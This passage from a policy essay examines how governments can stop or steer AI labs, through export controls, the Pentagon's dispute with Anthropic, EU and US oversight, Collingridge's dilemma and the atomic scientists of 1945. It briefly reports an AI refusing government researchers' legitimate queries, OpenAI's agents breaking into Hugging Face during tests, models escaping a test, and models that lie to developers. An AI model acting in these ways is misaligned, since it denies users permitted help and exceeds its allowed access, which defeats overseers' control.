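| Training of new models | Not forbidden, but foreign staff lost two of their tools |
| Stored weights | Anthropic kept them |
| Other American labs | No licence requirement |
| Foreign developers | None |

Anthropic's other work continued. It launched a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day Commerce lifted the controls, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the order did affect work inside the company, because many of its foreign-born employees needed the two models for their jobs. A longer ban might have slowed its research. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

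The order came three days after Fable's launch, so it could not undo anything attackers had already done with the model. It was also aimed at people using a model, and such an order would do little against a model that causes harm on its own before release. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and Kokotajlo's example of an AGI in a box also involves no customers to cut off.

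### A model that many people have copied

Commerce could stop Fable with one letter because one company controlled access to it. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can practically contain their spread. If 10,000 organizations downloaded a model and 99 per cent of them obeyed an order to delete it, 100 would still have it, and any of them could pass it on. The government's point of no return for such a model is the day the developer publishes the weights.

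Stopping one company's model may also delay attackers only for a limited time. If the best open models trail the leaders by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, attackers kept away from Fable could expect to download something similar that autumn. It might well come from a Chinese company, and a letter from Lutnick would not be effective there. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models.

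The government has more leverage over the chips that such models need. In November 2026 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first general rule since the Fable affair, which tightened control over foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The rule also removed a Biden-era control on model weights that nobody had enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

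### A model that the government needs

Fable had been out for only three days, so few people depended on it. Even so, when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back, federal agencies and more than 100 American companies were among the first to get it.

An order barring foreigners would not necessarily end the government's own access. Suppose the tax office used Fable to process most returns. Commerce could let the lab set up a separate service for the tax office's American staff and shut out everybody else. That would be a reasonable response to foreign hackers. But if the danger came from the model itself, the tax office's copy might be the one that most needed turning off, and the government would have to do without it. This is Alfour's soft point of no return, and the June order did not test whether a government would turn off a system it could not easily replace.

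### Who had the final say

The case suggests that states still have the final say over AI companies. Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, obeyed the order the same evening, although it thought the order was wrong and experts doubted its legal basis. OpenAI's board had a clearer right to dismiss Sam Altman than the Commerce Department had to shut Fable down, but only the department's decision held. The department had more leverage in practice than its formal authority gave it, partly because Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties and could not risk a long fight before its share sale.

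This power was also improvised, and its use depends on the official in charge. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, after a warning that reached Bessent because Jassy happened to be on the phone with the White House. Lutnick could change the terms as he liked. A different secretary might have ignored the warning, or used the same letter to punish a company for its politics.

Both conclusions seem right: the government could stop a model, but nobody could have relied on it to stop the right one. The case also shows how much depends on access to officials. Amazon got from Jassy's call to the shutdown in about a day and a half, far less time than passing a law would take. A researcher with better evidence about a more dangerous model, but no way to reach a cabinet secretary, might have had no influence.

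Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for decisions like this. A law could give that researcher somewhere to take her evidence, and it would still apply under the next secretary. The process would probably be slower, though, unless the law included emergency powers.

Using this power may also weaken it. Steptoe advised businesses not to rely on a single model for anything critical, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. If they do, a future order from Washington will cut off fewer of the people it is meant to stop.

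## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The June order ended after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. Less than four months before that order, a different part of the government, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), had tried to make Anthropic remove limits on its models. Anthropic refused, and the department spent most of 2026 finding out how it could respond.

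### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

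According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI would make possible.

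The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mostly about who had the right to decide how Claude could be used.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

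Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The department would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

### Two laws and two courts

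Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington.

| Measure | What the courts did |
|---|---|
| Trump's ban on use by federal agencies | Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic | The same |
| Designation under the first law | The same |
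| Designation under the second law | The Washington appeals court left it in force in April and upheld it in September |

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had just proposed treating Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

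In the Washington case, a three-judge panel refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The United States had attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. The second designation therefore still applied when Lin struck down the first in August, as Michael soon said in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

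The appeals court upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that the first law requires a hostile motive. The majority held that the second law does not require one, so it was enough that Hegseth could reasonably worry about Claude failing during an operation. The dissenting judge thought both laws required a hostile motive.

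The two courts directly disagreed on free speech. Lin found that the government had acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the appeals court found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

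### The power to leave

Nobody disputed that the department could stop buying Claude. Lin's rulings left it free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

Leaving still took a long time. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had moved about two-thirds of the way to other suppliers, and Michael said the disruption was minimal. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to its internal AI portal alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). It expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

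The department missed its deadline at the end of August. Eight months after the designation, a spokesperson said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which carries the BBC's report. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools are hard to remove once integrated.

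The lead time for leaving was therefore about eight months, which is quick for a system in use during a war. This shows that a state can give up an AI model it relies on. But the department was replacing one model with others that did similar work, so it did not have to manage without AI, which Alfour doubts governments would be willing to do.

Leaving also depended on other labs being willing to sell. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the department would have had nowhere comparable to go. A single lab's refusal could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but it could not keep AI out of them. (Amodei told his staff that the safety measures reported in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".)

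The threat to leave did not change Anthropic's mind, partly because the company had relatively little money at stake. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about a quarter of one per cent of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its stock market listing that November, a figure given in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### The power to punish

Hegseth's ban on contractors using Claude threatened to cost Anthropic far more than a lost contract. A manufacturer that sold parts to the navy would have had to stop using Claude even for its payroll. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

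Lin blocked that ban less than four weeks after Hegseth announced it. The surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of the department's own supply chain, including contractors' work for the department. This exclusion was still incomplete in October because the department had not published the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions, a figure no court has tested. The company kept both restrictions anyway and listed on the stock market on 19 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC the next day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

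The government also found it hard to avoid a company whose products it wanted. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use an early Mythos model. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, one person told the BBC that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

The punishment may affect other companies more than Anthropic. A smaller lab without large customers besides the Pentagon might quietly drop a restriction under pressure after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and nobody would hear about it.

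### The power to compel

Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, so his power to compel Anthropic went untested. It is not obvious what he would have gained by using the act. Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not see what the department asked the model, change it or shut it down. Forcing Anthropic to delete the two clauses would have removed only a legal obstacle, because no technical restriction enforced them.

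An order could not have made Claude better at the forbidden tasks either. If Amodei was right that Claude was too unreliable to control weapons on its own, the department would have needed Anthropic's engineers to improve it. A government can easily check whether a company has handed over a model, but checking whether reluctant engineers have done their best work on it is much harder.

This is one reason stopping a lab is easier than directing it. In June the Commerce Department only needed Anthropic to turn models off, and anyone with an account could see whether it had.

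### Models that the buyer cannot evaluate

In the memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". A government lawyer told Lin in March that Anthropic might alter its software if it disliked an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could alter models already in use after evidence showed that the company had no access to them. The government then worried that Anthropic could build something unwanted into a model before delivery or in a later update.

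At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*, 2026). Two of the appeals judges had suggested in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

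The lawyers described a real problem. If a model misbehaves once in every 100,000 requests, a tester who tries 10,000 requests has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, but an army that sends a million should expect it about ten times. The developer may know where to look because it chose the training data and ran its own tests. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before approving it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why those tests were inadequate.

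But the argument applies equally to every other lab's models, as the government conceded. Switching suppliers changed whom the department had to trust, but did not improve its ability to check what it bought.

This dependence on developers weakens a state in other ways too. If officials cannot judge for themselves whether Claude is ready to control weapons, they cannot tell whether Amodei's refusal is based on sound engineering or politics. They also cannot check a rival developer's claim that its own model is ready. A regulator trying to keep a dangerous model off the market would have the same problem, because much of its evidence would come from the company selling the model.

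### The case for the government

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him if he sets the wrong limits.

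Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack cannot wait for a company to discuss an exception. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

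The evidence that this was likely is thin. The appeals court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The court also relied on a claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then assured the department that Anthropic had no objection.

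The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop a navy supplier from using Claude for payroll. Anthropic also did not claim a general right to overrule commanders. Amodei publicly acknowledged that the department makes military decisions, and he was willing to lose the contract.

### A state may want fewer limits

In this dispute, the government used its power against a lab's own restrictions, whereas people who want governments to have more power over AI labs usually hope they will use it to make AI safer. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

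Anthropic's two limits were also weak because they were terms in one company's contract, so the department could avoid them by changing suppliers. If Congress banned the same two uses, the ban would apply whichever supplier the department used, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer cover those uses.

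## Binding rules in Europe and voluntary commitments in the United States

A law applies to every supplier, including those that would never have agreed to its terms in a contract. The European Union has such a law for AI, the AI Act, but few of the leading labs are based there. Most are based in the United States, which relies mainly on the labs' promises, except in a few states such as California.

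### What the European Commission can do

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later, on 2 August 2026, and uses it through a department called the AI Office.

Every provider must document how its model works, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, respect copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The news site Arab48 explains that developers can't avoid these extra duties by publishing a model under an open licence, though they have more time to comply for models released before August 2025.

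The Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate, and restrict the model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The maximum would therefore be €1.5 billion for a lab with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million.

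The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect in July 2026, delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), most of the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

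### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* as the 29th.) One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and was mostly about copyright. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

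On 11 September a journalist asked about the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and a Commission spokesman replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies the Commission had questioned. She also called a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel, whose 60 members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

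On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

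Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but Virkkunen said that a request for information is the usual first step and that an investigation might follow. By the start of December, the Commission had not announced a fine or restricted any model.

### What the United States asks of its labs

The US government was testing unreleased models before Trump's order of 2 June. By May, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations but had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

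The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the leading role to an intelligence agency, the NSA, whose director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of power grids or hospitals. The government helps select those partners. This part of the order does not authorize officials to require a licence or approval before release.

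An early draft would have made the review compulsory, and a later one allowed 90 days for it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump abandoned the 90-day version in May. He said he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

Officials settled the details by the start of August but did not publish them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model are classified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process productive.

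On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Each company made four commitments:

1. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
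2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure somebody acts on them.

The Accord has no penalties. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*.

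On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its three vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The Force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report to Trump on the risks of AI and what the government should do about them. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's charter covers whether labs should have to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get around their safeguards.

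The Force can make recommendations, but nothing published in October gave it the power to enforce the Accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, with an emphasis on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Neither body has a stated power to stop a lab from training a model.

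### A test for effective leverage

An authority's power over a lab isn't worth much unless the authority can see the problem, act in time, make the action hold, and bear the consequences of using that power. Failing at any one of these can leave it with only nominal leverage.

An authority with a 70 per cent chance of passing each of the four tests would pass all of them only 24 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent. The weakest test also limits how much an authority can gain by improving on the others. An authority with a 10 per cent chance of seeing a problem will deal with at most 10 per cent of problems, however large its fines are.

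| Test | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| See the problem | Labs must report serious incidents, but the Commission lacks a full picture | The government tests unreleased models if the lab agrees |
| Act in time | Took ten weeks to follow up its first questions | Once shut a model down within hours, using a different law |
| Make the action hold | Can close the European market, but the labs are elsewhere | The labs are within reach, but can abandon their promises |
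| Bear the cost | Would lose access to leading models | Would hurt its own industry and its lead over China |

The United States is better placed to see a dangerous model before release. But the NSA's threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that lies to its developers but is only average at hacking could fall below it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test. Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access, which makes it harder for them to insist on seeing more.

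Both systems focus on the release of models, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after a model escaped, when it may be impossible to bring the model back under control.

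The break-in was in July, but the Commission did not send its specific questions about such incidents until 6 November, though it had held its new powers for only the last three of those months. The delay looks long compared with the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead, according to Epoch AI's figures. By the time the Commission has evaluated a model and decided what to do about it, a more dangerous one may be available.

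An American review can take place before release, but it helps only if the government can act on what it finds. Under the June order, a lab that learns of a serious flaw on day 29 can still release the model. However, the order leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable offline. A lab that ignores a bad result therefore risks government action.

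Europe has less power over what labs do in California. If the Commission withdrew a model from the European market, the developer could still train the next one. A fine of €1.5 billion might not persuade a lab to delay a product worth €3 billion in profit. The Commission would also have to restrict the model, and the lab could challenge that restriction in court.

Stopping a model would hurt Europe and the United States in different ways. European companies and hospitals that relied on a recalled model would lose it while their American competitors kept it, and Europe has few models of its own to offer them. Washington could stop a model for everyone, but it would be hurting companies that bring it tax revenue and military advantages. Trump said at the signing of the Accord that "Whoever wins SI is going to win." A president who believes this will be hard to persuade to slow an American lab.

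On these tests, the United States has more leverage over the leading labs, and the EU is more firmly committed to using the leverage it has. An American official who wanted to act against a lab could probably do much more than Virkkunen could. But her successor will inherit her duties and powers, whereas the White House could end the American reviews without a vote in Congress.

### The case for using market access

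Any company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, wherever it is based. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received the August requests. No Chinese company signed the White House Accord.

This leverage is limited by the profit a lab makes in Europe. A lab that made €4 billion a year from European customers would accept a safety rule that cost it €1 billion a year, but it would do better to leave if the rule cost €5 billion. The prospect of losing access to the European market can therefore persuade labs to accept audits and better security, but it is unlikely to persuade them to accept a long halt to training, which would put their business everywhere at risk.

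The benefits may still spread beyond Europe. A lab that tests a model thoroughly before selling it in France will usually sell the same model in America, so Americans benefit from a test their own government did not require. If the lab skips the tests and leaves Europe instead, the public will at least know.

### The case for voluntary terms

Voluntary terms are much quicker to agree on than binding rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The Trump administration had a finished testing framework two months after the June order. Because AI changes so fast, an imperfect arrangement already in place may be more useful than a better one that arrives after a dangerous model does.

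A promise may also become harder to break over time. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes several ways this could happen. Customers could write the Accord's four commitments into their contracts, and insurers could ask for them. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care could look at industry practice, even if that company never signed. Regulators could pursue a signatory for deceiving the public if it claimed controls it didn't have, and investors in a listed company could have been misled too. The Accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". California had already turned some of the labs' voluntary practices into law with SB 53.

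Some of this depends on the terms being public. The Accord is public, but the June framework is not, so a court can't hold a company to a benchmark that only the NSA and a few developers have seen. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, expects in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies will face informal pressure to join the reviews anyway, because a company that stays out while its competitors take part may look careless.

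Action over a broken promise is also limited because a company can withdraw the promise first, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. If companies write the promises, courts and insurers may later adopt whatever standard the companies found convenient.

Informal power can also be abused. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had already been in such a conflict with the Pentagon. A company in that position may take part in a "voluntary" review because it is afraid to refuse.

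### Why the power often comes before the reason to use it

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects both approaches. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

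A government can weigh the evidence sensibly every year and still never act. In a hypothetical example, a technology may cause 100 units of harm. Officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of this in year 1, and their estimate doubles every year as evidence comes in. The cost of controlling the technology also doubles every year.

| Year | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
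| 1 | 10 per cent | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 per cent | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 per cent | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 per cent | 80 | 120 |

In every year, control costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. If the harm happens, it will be obvious that the government should have paid the 15 units in year 1, but it could not have known that at the time.

Europe legislated early and ran into the first half of the dilemma. The 2021 proposal mostly sorted AI by its uses, such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those later but concentrated on models that companies put on the market, so lawyers are arguing about whether the rules cover a model that breaks out of a test. The United States is running into the second half of the dilemma, because Trump is waiting for a clearer reason to regulate while the labs become richer and the government uses more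 of their models.

Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions in a way that lets mistakes be found quickly and corrected cheaply. Suppose the government in the table spends 2 units in year 1 on inspectors, legal powers and a tested way of shutting systems down, and that this keeps the later cost of control at 30 or below. Acting then becomes worthwhile in year 3, when the expected harm is 40. The government doesn't have to be sure of the danger in year 1 to justify this early spending.

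Compulsory incident reporting is one of the easier preparations a government can make. It helps officials learn sooner that something has gone wrong, without restricting what labs do. The EU already requires it, though Virkkunen's complaint about learning of incidents from the press shows that the reports need checking. The American government has yet to decide whether to do the same. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force will review how the government hears about such incidents and recommend improvements under existing powers. A new legal duty covering every lab would probably need Congress.

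## The atomic scientists and the failure of international control, 1945 to 1949

The physicists who first saw that an atomic bomb was possible knew about the danger before anyone had built anything, an advantage that regulators of new technology usually lack. They used their influence to get the bomb made and had much less of it left when they later wanted to control the weapon.

### From a letter to an army project

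In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in the United States, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. The letter warned that a chain reaction in uranium could produce a new kind of bomb and urged the government to act quickly (*Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, 1939). Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt replied eight days later that he had set up a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

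According to *Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939* (2015), a page on an anonymous blog, the board approved only $6,000 for graphite and uranium, and large-scale work did not begin until 6 December 1941. That was more than two years after Einstein's letter, which had the president's attention and is often credited with starting the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, allowed each worker to know only what the job required. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early atomic negotiations and their lessons for people working on AI, describes how this secrecy increased his power. He was first responsible for building factories, then took on security and intelligence, and eventually helped make foreign policy. He could win an argument by pointing out that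 his opponents had not seen the secret evidence.

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate over its control. Bohr believed he had made an impact on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes".

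### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. In May 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes refused to show it to the new president, Harry Truman.

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret report for the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The scientists suggested first showing it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that if the United States secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it, other countries would not believe later claims that it wanted the weapon abolished.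 They expected an arms race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

But the Franck Report also said that if international control had little chance of success, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would show rivals that the bomb worked. The United States might do better to keep the bomb secret and extend its lead. Whether to reveal the weapon therefore depended on whether the government would seriously seek an agreement.

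According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee's chairman, the Nobel laureate James Franck, took the committee's report to Washington on 12 June. An aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he gave it to an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. He added that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

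The Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June that the army use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Its Scientific Panel consisted of Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer and two other leading physicists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the panel was created partly to appease scientists unhappy about military use of the bomb. On 16 June the panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) endorsed "direct military use" and said that scientists had no special competence in political problems. The committee agreed on 21 June, according to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department.

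The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020) argues that the bombings might not have happened if the government had listened to Franck's group. That may be true, but the Interim Committee had made its decision ten days before the group finished its report, and the committee's most trusted scientists disagreed with the report.

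Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. He wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test, and 69 colleagues signed it with him. The petition asked for less than the Franck Report had. It urged Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

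Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

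Truman could have called off the attack with a single order at any time in those 20 days. The scientists' chance to influence him ended earlier because they had lost access to him, probably by the time Byrnes turned Szilard away.

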